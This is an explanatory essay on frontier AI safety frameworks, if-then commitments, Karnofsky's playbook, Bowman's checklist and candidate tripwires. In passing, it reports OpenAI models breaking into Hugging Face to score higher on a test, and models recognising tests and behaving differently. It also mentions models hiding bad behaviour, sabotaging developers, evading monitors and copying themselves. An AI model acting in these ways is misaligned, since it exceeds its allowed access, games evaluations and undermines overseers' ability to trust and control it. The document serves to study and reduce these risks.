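# Safety plans, checklists and pre-committed responses in frontier AI projects

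## What safety plans, checklists and if-then commitments are

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, write documents that set out in advance what dangers they expect from their models and what they will do about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known of these companies. Some of the documents are plans of work. Others are checklists to go through before a model moves to its next stage, or contain if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place or will stop.

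Much of the worry is about misuse, since a model that is good at biology or hacking could help people do harm they could not do alone. The rest is about misalignment, a model's tendency to use its abilities against people's intentions, for instance by sabotaging its developers' work.

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous AI abilities to protections and decisions. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its own framework, it noted that California, New York and the European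 Union have begun to require them. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, in part because most are recent, little information is public and no standard outside audit exists.

### From training run to release

A developer first pre-trains a model by feeding billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. When the network makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. The numbers that record these strengths, called model weights, make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. In post-training, the developer makes the raw model useful, for example by rewarding good answers, and alternates this training with tests until it is satisfied with the results. The developer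 then combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web browsing and filters, and deploys it within the company, to customers, or both.

A written rule can apply to four decisions about a model: whether to start training it, use it internally, release it, or withdraw it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. A developer can also stop work on a model already under way. Eight of the twelve policies that METR compared include conditions for halting development, and nine include conditions for halting deployment.

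Staff can use a model before customers do, including to help build the next one. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model this way. OpenAI models in internal use broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its own training.

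A developer can release a model to a small group, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the rules that determine whether, how and on what terms a system reaches users. One such rule requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows external release and large-scale internal use only after the responsible body finds the safety case adequate.

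In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted safety cases from British industries that already use them, and thought they could also inform decisions about whether to continue training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the usual focus on release, because a case written for that one decision tends to argue only that the finished system does nothing bad. A better case would also cover the care its makers took throughout development.

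A developer may also have to withdraw a model after release. Users find new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections), so Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a safety case and to revoke approval when new evidence invalidates it. A developer can withdraw a model only if it has kept the weights on its own machines, because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

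At each of these moments, most of what a developer knows comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous field when testers try hard to draw out its best work. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

### One danger, three tools

Suppose a developer expects its next model to find software flaws well enough to help an outsider break into a company's network.

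A safety plan for that model sets out the work to be done. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, wants a plan to answer "who does what, when, how and why?" For example, one team might build a mock company network to test the model on, and would need to finish before training ends so that people know what the model can do by the release date. Another team might train filters that spot requests for attack code. BlueDot complains that most AI safety plans are really lists of goals or vague principles; "reduce cyber risk" would be an example. It also wants a plan to be sufficient, meaning that if people carry out every action, the world ends up in a good state. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, uses something looser that he calls a playbook, a set of actions that are each useful even if the others fail.

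A developer uses a checklist to confirm that the necessary work has been done before a given step. Before a release, for example, someone would have to answer whether the testers used the final version of the model and gave it the tools a real attacker would have, and whether specialists tried hard to get past the filters and failed. A "no" to either question should delay the release. "Checklist" can also mean a list of long-term goals that a company should reach before its models become very powerful, not tied to any single decision.

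In an if-then commitment, a company decides how it will respond to a bad test result before it has the result. Karnofsky gave the basic form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. X is the capability threshold, or tripwire. Y is a set of safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring, limits on access and protection of the weights. In the cyber example, the company might promise that if the model takes over the mock network even once in ten attempts, only vetted users will get access until its misuse filters work. Companies can also leave a margin, called a buffer, by acting on test results that fall somewhat short of the real danger.

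These tools depend on each other. A company with a commitment but no plan may find that the filters it needs do not exist when its model crosses the threshold, and that its only honest option is to stop. If it has a checklist but no commitment, it can write "no" beside an item and still release the model. If nobody has listed what the testers must do, a reassuring result may mean only that they did not test thoroughly.

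Companies' frameworks combine these elements. In OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches a High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches a Critical threshold also needs them during development. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025, chiefly against the risk that people with modest skills and resources would use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps capability thresholds alongside a roadmap of public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. It also provides for Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the total risk from Anthropic's models and of the company's reasons for proceeding.

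### Three ways to help and three ways to fail

A document lowers risk only if it changes what people do. One way is to get them to do the work earlier. A company that expects a dangerous ability in two years can work out when it will need better filters and tighter security, and hire accordingly. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function" and says its policy helped it develop more accurate classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. The claim is at least specific, because Anthropic names the standard it was trying to meet and the tool it built.

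The document might also constrain a later decision. Pressure to release is greatest when a model is finished and rivals are close behind, which is a poor time to start deciding how much danger is too much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites OpenAI's April 2026 model, GPT-5.5, as a case where a commitment worked. The model completed a simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and introduced deployment safeguards and a Trusted Access programme. These steps are consistent with the commitment but don't prove that it changed what OpenAI did, because a careful company might have restricted such a model anyway.

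Publishing a threshold also lets regulators, journalists and the company's own employees compare it with the company's conduct. But the company still holds most of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and Anthropic requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in certain circumstances.

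All of this depends on the document having the right contents, and it may not. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also from April 2026, completed the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while the company's earlier Opus 4.6 never completed it. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, this triggered no protocol under the RSP because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic therefore had to rely on judgement, rather than a written trigger, in deciding what to do about the model's hacking ability.

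A threshold can also be too hard to apply. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results are not enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies might settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish them.

A company may also fail to follow a sound document. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed where it had not followed the policy to the letter. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the buffer that the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. The missing techniques are more serious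 than the three-day delay, because testing without them can make a model look weaker than it is, and the model could then cross a threshold undetected.

Finally, a company may change its commitments when they start to constrain it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if others do not. It says that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace.

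A company that discovers a bad rule should fix it, but a company can also revise a rule to avoid complying with it. After missing its three-month testing deadline, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests are poor ones. That may have been a sensible fix, or Anthropic may have loosened the rule because it had become inconvenient. A reader who has only the two versions of the text cannot tell which.

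The evidence is stronger for some of these ways of helping and failing than for others. Practitioners' plans and the arguments for committing early explain how a document should work, but they don't show that it does. Readers of the published frameworks can find missing or vague content but can't see whether staff follow the frameworks. Surveys and scorecards add expert judgement, mostly about what companies have put in writing. Controlled trials can isolate the effect of a checklist or an if-then plan, but they come from other fields and their results may not carry over to AI companies. The best evidence of conduct is the record of models that reached a threshold, together with incidents, which also reveal dangers that nobody had planned for. Revision histories show which promises lasted once they became hard to keep.

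## Two practitioners' plans: Karnofsky's playbook and Bowman's checklist

In June 2023, three months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. The essay describes what he thought people could do to make a catastrophe from misaligned AI less likely. On 3 September 2024, Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*, which lists what Anthropic or a similar company would have to achieve for superhuman AI to turn out well. Both men argue from experience and report no experiments. Some of what they expected can now be checked against later events.

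### Why Karnofsky wanted a playbook

Karnofsky uses the word "plan" only for situations in which people fail unless they do several specific things. A founder needs a plan, for example, because a company won't get started if the founder does nothing. He thinks AI risk is different, because there is a real chance that AI systems won't take over even if the field of AI safety stays as small as it was in 2023 and produces no surprising insights. He calls that chance "obviously not good enough", but it means that a single useful action can improve the odds even if people neglect the others.

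Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a plan has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of working, and fails unless all four work. It succeeds about 6% of the time. Now suppose people can take four separate actions, each of which removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Taking all four cuts the risk by about a third, and taking only two still cuts it by 19%.

The playbook's appeal therefore depends on how bad the starting odds are. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain without several breakthroughs will get little comfort from a 19% cut. Karnofsky knows that many people hold this view, and says he usually can't see why they are so confident.

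Karnofsky pictures success in two stages. Developers first have to build AI that is both roughly human-level and safe, which he thinks could turn out to be trivial or "fiendishly hard". They then have to deal with the risk that someone else deploys a dangerous system. He hopes careful developers will come to outnumber careless ones and slow them down, partly by using their own safe AI for safety research and monitoring.

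The playbook describes four kinds of action that could help with this. For each, Karnofsky asks how much a small improvement would help, how much a large success would help even if the other three went badly, and what objections people raise.

**Alignment research.** Modest progress in checking models' work might be enough if alignment is fairly easy. A model may simply learn to do what its supervisors intend if training rarely rewards it for deceiving them. One convincing demonstration of a model hiding its bad behaviour would also strengthen the case for rules. A large success would be a cheap method that still works on systems far more capable than people, though Karnofsky didn't expect one soon. The main worry is that AI will quickly surpass human ability before anyone has safe human-level systems to help align more capable ones. He considered this plausible but saw no reason to think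 it more likely than not. He thought even a few months with such systems could allow a lot of automated research.

**Standards and monitoring.** Karnofsky imagined a rough voluntary standard. If a model seemed able to copy itself and survive without human help, its developer could not deploy it or train much larger models until the developer had given strong assurances. Reputable outsiders would try to break into the company's systems, and the company would publicly explain why it believed the model was aligned. He expected companies to find ways around such a standard, such as picking a lenient auditor, and he supposed that a company could abandon it as long as it disclosed the decision. He thought the standard would still help, because releasing a model that nobody could show to be safe would bring bad publicity and make employees unhappy.

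In Karnofsky's large-success scenario, a few companies would first adopt the standard, not adopting it would start to look odd, and a profession of auditors and test designers would develop. Governments would later hire these people and copy their frameworks into law, and the United States might then enforce the rules abroad. The main objection is that standards slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. Karnofsky called this a serious risk, but thought that careless companies might struggle to attract the best staff and customers.

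**A successful, careful lab.** A company that nearly kept up with its rivals while worrying more about alignment could earn money for safety research, develop good practices for others to copy, and give safety-minded people experience that would make them influential elsewhere. If it got several months ahead, it could put its first human-level systems to work on alignment before anyone else had such systems. But Karnofsky admits that an AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and that its leaders can always argue for moving fast now so that they can do good later. He knows of no failsafe way to tell whether they deserve trust.

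At this point in the essay he discloses that his wife is co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His household therefore stood to gain if readers accepted this part of the argument. He later joined Anthropic full-time, in January 2025. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they give readers good reason to want support for it from people without such a stake.

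**Information security.** Karnofsky thought a handful of very good security specialists could make stealing a powerful model difficult and unreliable, even for a state. He saw little scope for a dramatic success, except in the far-fetched case that someone builds an environment secure enough to hold a misaligned AI more capable than people. Sceptics tend to say either that the situation is hopeless or that companies can hire ordinary security professionals. He replied to the first group that imperfect protection is worth having. It helps if each attempt at theft takes months, and a thief may also need the software and working methods that surround the weights.

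Critics of the playbook focused on the careful lab. One argued that a safety-minded company at the frontier makes its rivals move faster, and guessed that Anthropic's existence had already brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Karnofsky answered that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months. He also said he had worried more about this effect in mid-2022, before ChatGPT set off a rush that one more company could do little to worsen. Nobody in this exchange had a way to measure the effect.

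The same critic wanted more in the playbook about slowing the race. Karnofsky saw standards as the way to do that. He thought the world might stop AI development that nobody could show to be safe, though he did not think it would stop development unconditionally.

### Bowman's three periods and twenty-five goals

Bowman's essay, *The Checklist*, is narrower, since it concerns what a single company should do. He wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic, and that most people there would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

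He begins with assumptions that he thinks plausible enough to plan around, though none is certain. AI that matches people across the board is possible, will probably arrive this decade if so, and will arrive in a world not very different from today's. Bowman calls it transformative AI and defines it roughly as a system that could replace a human in any job that people can do remotely, including AI research. He assumes that:

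- transformative AI could speed up AI research so much that far more capable systems follow within months or a few years;
- these systems could pursue large goals on their own for long stretches, and could be extraordinarily destructive if companies deployed them carelessly;
- it takes real effort to make such systems behave as their developers intend, and more effort as they become more powerful.

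A reader who rejects one of these assumptions will want a different list. For example, if progress from human-level to superhuman AI took twenty years, a company could postpone much of the preparation until it had human-level systems to study.

Bowman divides the work into three periods. In the first, "Preparation", models fall short of transformative AI, and the company does most of its safety work. In the second, transformative AI exists and greatly speeds up research, but people can still roughly follow what it does. The third begins when models are broadly superhuman. By then, he argues, a company has either solved the main safety problems or is unlikely to recover from a major error. He loosely matches the second period to ASL-4 and the third to ASL-5, two of Anthropic's safety levels, but says he takes the goals more seriously than the division into periods.

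Bowman's checklist has 19 goals for the first period, 6 for the second and none for the third. He left the last list empty because he hoped governments and other institutions would be making the important decisions by then. The table groups the goals by subject.

| Subject | Before transformative AI (19) | Once transformative AI exists (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the company | Stay near the frontier; build research infrastructure that can adapt quickly; prepare to pause or withdraw a model | |
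| Models' behaviour | Largely solve alignment for early transformative AI; make it reliably harmless | Find ways to align much more capable systems; deploy very dangerous systems carefully |
| Measuring danger | Build tests for ASL-4 and ASL-5; forecast capabilities and protections; produce clear demonstrations of new risks | Test constantly |
| Rules and proof of safety | Write an adequate RSP; prepare safety cases; advance interpretability; collect evidence of robustness; do further basic science; stress-test safety cases; adjudicate them | |
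| Security | Meet the ASL-3 and ASL-4 standards for weights; protect research secrets | Meet the ASL-5 standard |
| The wider world | Help society withstand AI's effects | Offer tools for high-stakes decisions |
| Welfare of AI systems | Lay the groundwork for commitments | Treat it as a major priority |

Bowman starts with staying near the frontier, which he calls perhaps the top priority of the first period, subject to the RSP's safety constraints, because safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Like Karnofsky, he is betting on a careful lab, and his plan is open to the same objection that it speeds up the race.

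Bowman wants models to be "reliably harmless", meaning that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it. Staff would test the safeguards by deliberately building small misaligned systems and seeing whether these could get past the monitoring. Bowman thought this work might matter as much as alignment research in the early years, largely because it is easier to tell whether safeguards are working.

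Seven of the goals concern rules and proof of safety. Bowman expected Anthropic to promise to write a safety case that met certain broad criteria, because he did not think it could list in advance the exact tests an ASL-4 model would have to pass. He therefore wanted staff to keep a few detailed draft safety cases for the situations they were most likely to face, and to revise them as they learned more. Staff would choose research projects based on whether the results would go into one of these drafts. For example, if a draft depends on the claim that a monitor catches nearly all sabotage attempts, and nobody has measured how often it misses one, measuring that is an obvious next experiment.

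Some of these safety cases would need to show that test results are still valid once a model can recognise a test. Bowman hoped that some of the strongest evidence would come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. If that research fell short, he expected to rely on experts and automated systems that try to break the safeguards, and on basic research into how risks increase as models grow.

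A team that has spent months building a safeguard may not be the best judge of it. Bowman assigns the job of challenging the team's claims to two other groups at Anthropic, the Compliance team for security and the Alignment Stress-Testing team for other technical measures. They look for weaknesses in any claim that a safety argument depends on, and they must also approve important discretionary decisions. It is hard for them to stay close enough to the work to understand it without doing so much of it that they end up reviewing their own work.

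Anthropic's board makes the final decision to deploy a new frontier model. Bowman expected it to decide reasonably but saw little reason for outsiders to trust that it would. He proposed the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. The test supposes that another company adopts Anthropic's RSP under a leader who thinks concern about catastrophic risk is nonsense. A well-written policy would still make that company behave safely, or at least fail visibly. Bowman doubted that the RSP could pass unless Anthropic committed to defer to outside organisations on the biggest decisions. He thought the lack of organisations that could do this well was the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not directly fix.

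The goal of preparing to pause or withdraw a model follows from the RSP as it stood in 2024, which might have required Anthropic to stop for as long as it took to develop adequate safeguards, with no guarantee of succeeding by a given date. Bowman thinks preparation could determine whether the company recovered from the damage to its finances and morale. Staff would also need to know how to carry out the pause quickly and without technical or logistical problems.

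Several goals from the first period become harder to meet in the second. Bowman expected security to require measures such as air gaps, which cut computers off from outside networks and would make it hard for many researchers to do their work. He also expected testing with a buffer to stop working, because AI-driven research could constantly produce advances worth testing.

### What critics said about the checklist

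The most detailed objection concerned security. In Bowman's plan, early transformative AI, which he defines as AI that can do AI research, would have ASL-4 protection. This should hold against everyone except the most sophisticated state attackers. One safety researcher replied that a state could use a stolen system to speed up its own programme, and that the strongest states would try hardest to steal one. The researcher wanted a company to be able to resist those states' top-priority operations by the time AI makes AI research more than five times as productive.

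Bowman recognizes this threat. He predicts that the weights of transformative AI will be among the most sought-after resources in history, and he puts the ASL-5 security standard in his second period. The disagreement is about the interval before a company meets that standard. He chose ASL-4 for the interval partly because he thought it was about the most the company could do without heavily disrupting its research and products. His account of the disruption is fair, but a single gap in security is enough for a theft, and by his own account the incentive to steal is already enormous.

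The same researcher thought the end of the plan was unclear. Bowman wants the company to have "fully, perfectly solved" alignment, or a related problem that is almost as hard, before models become far more capable than people. Institutions with democratic legitimacy would then decide what to do. The researcher doubted that anyone would find a perfect solution in time. They proposed stopping earlier, at systems about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough for people to rely on their advice. Governments would then delay anything much smarter for several years. Another commenter doubted that the US government could organise and enforce such a delay.

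Another complaint is that Bowman doesn't plan for missing his safety targets. He asks the company to prepare for a pause but doesn't say what it should do if the pause drags on and its rivals keep going. The researcher thought a company should plan either to destroy itself as a business or to proceed with more risk than it would normally accept. The complaint became harder to dismiss in 2025, when Anthropic's own alignment researchers wrote that they were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know whether they had.

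Other readers said that the checklist was not a plan. One compared it to a joke business plan whose middle step is a row of question marks, because it tells a company to solve alignment without explaining how. The same reader added that a company would be vastly better off doing everything on the list than not. Bowman might accept much of this, because he presents the goals as topics to cover when the company writes more detailed plans.

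Bowman uses "alignment" in the narrow sense of a developer being able to steer its systems, and critics also asked why anyone should expect developers or governments to steer them well. People with that much power may abuse it or be wrong about what is good. Bowman closes by hoping that decisions will go to institutions with the legitimacy and "the wisdom" to make them well, but he says little about where this wisdom will come from. His one goal on the subject is to offer AI tools that help people deliberate, forecast and reach agreement, and he puts it in the second period, when governments would already be dealing with the upheaval.

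### What the plans have in common

BlueDot's criteria help assess the complaint that these documents aren't plans. BlueDot says a plan must be sufficient, action-orientated, feasible and encompassing (SAFE). An encompassing plan covers every country and the whole period until the world is safe. BlueDot considers it desirable but optional for a plan to be clear, robust when parts of it fail, informed by evidence, specific and positive about the future.

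Karnofsky's playbook is not sufficient, and he doesn't intend it to be. He recommends actions that help a little even if the rest fail, which is also why the playbook does well on robustness. Bowman's checklist comes closer to covering everything one company needs to do, and in places it names the team responsible. It has almost no dates, and it was never meant to cover other companies or governments. Both would struggle with BlueDot's feasibility test, which generally rules out asking people to act strongly against their own interests. A commercial company would be acting strongly against its own interests if it paused for an unknown length of time while its rivals continued.

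A later set of recommendations, written for companies that already want to act responsibly, cites Bowman's essay. It borrows heavily from the researcher who criticised Bowman on security, and it handles timing differently. A company would have to be able to introduce extreme security within about three months, but would not have to operate under it straight away. The suggested limits are around $10 billion up front, another $10 billion a year and a 75% slowdown in research. The company should start physical work now, such as refitting data centres, because AI will not be able to do much to speed it up later. The recommendations also include letting staff speak openly about risk and deciding in advance what to do with AI that can replace top scientists.

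All three documents ask companies to:

- do alignment research, and assume that it may fail;
- protect model weights against theft;
- test for dangerous abilities and decide in advance what the results will lead to;
- let outsiders check their safety claims;
- be ready to stop if they can't make a model safe enough.

The three lists differ on how much safety a company should give up to keep pace with its rivals. Karnofsky and Bowman both see great value in a careful company that stays near the frontier. The third list recommends several costly precautions even if they make a company less competitive.

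People who work on these problems know things that outsiders don't, such as which safeguards engineers can build and how much disruption a company will tolerate. Their lists are therefore good evidence of what the work involves, but much weaker evidence that it would be enough. Nobody has yet brought superhuman AI into the world safely, so no expert has a record of being right about how to do it, and neither Karnofsky nor Bowman estimates how much risk each item would remove. The overlap between the lists is also weaker evidence than it would be if the writers had worked separately. They read each other's writing, and Karnofsky and Bowman both have ties to Anthropic.

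### What happened next

Karnofsky's forecast about standards roughly came true. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Other companies followed, and several governments began to require frameworks by law. Karnofsky helped bring this about by working with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies, so the result is better evidence that his strategy could work than that he is good at predicting events.

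In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that much of the most promising regulation came down to requiring companies to have a safety framework. He did not think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under set conditions, which were the core of the standard he had imagined in 2023. He observed that lawmakers cared a great deal about what companies could do without slowing down, so it was much easier to require something that companies already did. This is still the copying he predicted, but he had not stressed that if the law follows existing practice, companies can keep it weak by doing little.

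His bet on a careful lab is harder to assess. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (July 2025), he said that Anthropic had kept up with its rivals better than he had expected, given the effort it puts into safety. He thought that people who care about safety want to work there, which gives the company a stronger staff and so more room to spend effort on precautions. He is well informed but far from neutral, since his wife manages Anthropic, as he acknowledged while jokingly praising its management.

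His view of how such a company should behave had also changed. In 2023 he thought that a careful lab could avoid adding much to the race by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had. Two years later he said that Anthropic should care a lot about winning. He told 80,000 Hours that many developers don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down, so they would welcome Anthropic's departure as a better chance to win. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns left the industry. If he is right about the other companies, the case for taking part gets stronger. But the limit on releases had been one of his answers to people who feared that a careful lab would speed up the race, and that limit is hard to reconcile with trying to win.

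Bowman's goals have had mixed results. He expected Anthropic to meet its ASL-3 commitments mainly with monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and it did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes how much work this took. Engineers had to build filters into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap to run, and update them as those systems changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who could have an exemption, and persuaded partners that host the models to use the same protections. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to jailbreak in the areas ASL-3 covers without something like the RSP. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

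The security goals went less well. The ASL-3 standard led to a concerted effort, much of it on limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying something as large as a model would be slow. But staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the new controls. He also worries that the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats.

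The prospects were worse beyond ASL-3. In early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next important thresholds within two years. According to Karnofsky, staff understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. He saw no plausible way to provide it in time without a pause that might last years or a security effort that slowed the company just as much. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that defence against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". The critic who wanted that level of security early may have been right about the danger, but the company had no way to provide it by the time it seemed to be needed.

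Much of Bowman's list relied on safety cases, which Anthropic has since moved away from. A safety case has to argue that a model meets a standard. The Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 instead describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. He may be right, but a company can accurately report a high risk and still proceed, whereas a failed safety case was supposed to stop it.

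Bowman had also hoped for test results clear enough to convince outsiders of a danger. This had not happened in biology by February 2026, when Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial.

Anthropic now promises that in certain circumstances independent experts will see its Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. When it announced this in February 2026, none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running pilots. Bowman wanted a stronger arrangement, in which a company would hand over the decision itself to outside organisations. He wanted there to be several of these, so widely trusted that a company would look suspicious if it avoided them. Under the new policy, Anthropic picks the reviewers, and they examine its reasoning in public.

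In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Bowman had wanted the company to prepare for a pause that would end only when adequate safeguards existed, but its policy no longer commits it to such a pause.

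## Why commit in advance, and where to set the trigger

The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped was one part of an if-then commitment, and such commitments are easier to judge when all their parts are laid out. In his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky invented an example so that no company's commercial or legal aims would complicate it.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky gives the example of a model capable enough to act as an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons of mass destruction, which could help anyone who had access to it. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those people want to.

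Karnofsky describes a tripwire by imagining a malicious person who has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The company then needs a test. Ideally it would give the model to people like this, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can ask volunteers to do similarly difficult but harmless laboratory work. They can also have a human expert advise volunteers by chat to see where advice helps most, then turn the transcripts into quick questions for models. In 2024 most tests were simpler still and checked whether a model could answer questions about chemistry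 or biology.

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, said that companies were arguing for safety mainly from what their models could not do. A model that fails a biology quiz would make a poor adviser, for example, though passing doesn't show that it would make a good one. Painter expected such arguments to get harder to make. METR had built AI research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people do in their first two hours. Once researchers can't write a task that the model fails, the company has to watch for something else, such as incident reports, or show that its safeguards would hold even if the model were dangerous.

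Karnofsky requires two safeguards for a model that has crossed the tripwire. The company may offer the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. The company passes this test only if specialists try to get the advice and fail. The company may also store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

If the company can't provide these safeguards, it must not deploy the model or even store it. The ban on storage is much harsher, because a company that discovers after training that its model has crossed the tripwire already has the weights and could comply only by deleting them. In practice, the commitment needs a buffer so that the company stops training earlier, when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

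For a company that publishes its weights, the same tripwire could rule out release altogether, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. Karnofsky sees a case for that rule but leaves the question open, since published weights also bring large benefits.

Some commitments contain an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. In the version Painter describes, the company would have to tell the authorities that the overall risk is now intolerable, press for government intervention, and be open about this with its employees and the public.

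### Six candidate tripwires

A company also has to decide which abilities deserve a commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that companies had published tripwires with little explanation of how they chose them. He proposed five criteria:

- there is a plausible way for the ability to cause harm;
- the safeguards may be hard to put in place, since a company can simply adopt easy ones now;
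- the damage could be very high, meaning a real chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion;
- the description is clear enough to guide the design of demanding tests;
- models might have the ability fairly soon.

He then sketched six tripwires that might meet them. For each, he described a "limit eval", the hardest test people could realistically run within a year or so.

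| Ability | Main danger | Limit eval |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert on making and releasing a basic chemical or biological weapon | Far more people could attempt an attack | Novices use the model to do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty |
| Raise several modest state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | More states could secretly develop advanced weapons | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
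| Make professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect | Those willing to break the rules on AI use, or those with the most money, could sway elections | Persuasion experts use AI to try to beat the best known cost per vote |
| Raise a modest state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Attacks on power and water plants; theft of secrets and model weights | Hackers use the model to attempt top-level attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part |
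| Find or exploit valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Attackers could overwhelm the people who repair software | Researchers who look for flaws use the model and measure how many more they find |
| Do the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or greatly speed up AI progress in some other way | New dangers could appear faster than people can prepare | The model attempts real research tasks; developers watch for faster progress |

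Karnofsky thinks that if a model does well on a limit eval, the company should assume it may well have the ability being tested, and act on that. The model may still be less dangerous than it looks, because a controlled test differs from the real world, but there is no harder test left to run.

His criteria exclude some serious harms. If a model made large-scale fraud easier, for example, banks might see early cases and improve their detection before losses grew too large. He also thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than for some others. Damage from cyberattacks is hard to estimate, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. He suggested that the best response to persuasive models might sometimes be to let everyone use them, since a ban would favour people who ignore it.

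The research tripwire affects all the others because, as Painter points out, a company whose AI improves itself can't say with confidence what its next models will be unable to do. Early policies focused more on whether a model could copy itself across the internet and fund itself through fraud, but Painter had come to think automated research was the more important turning point.

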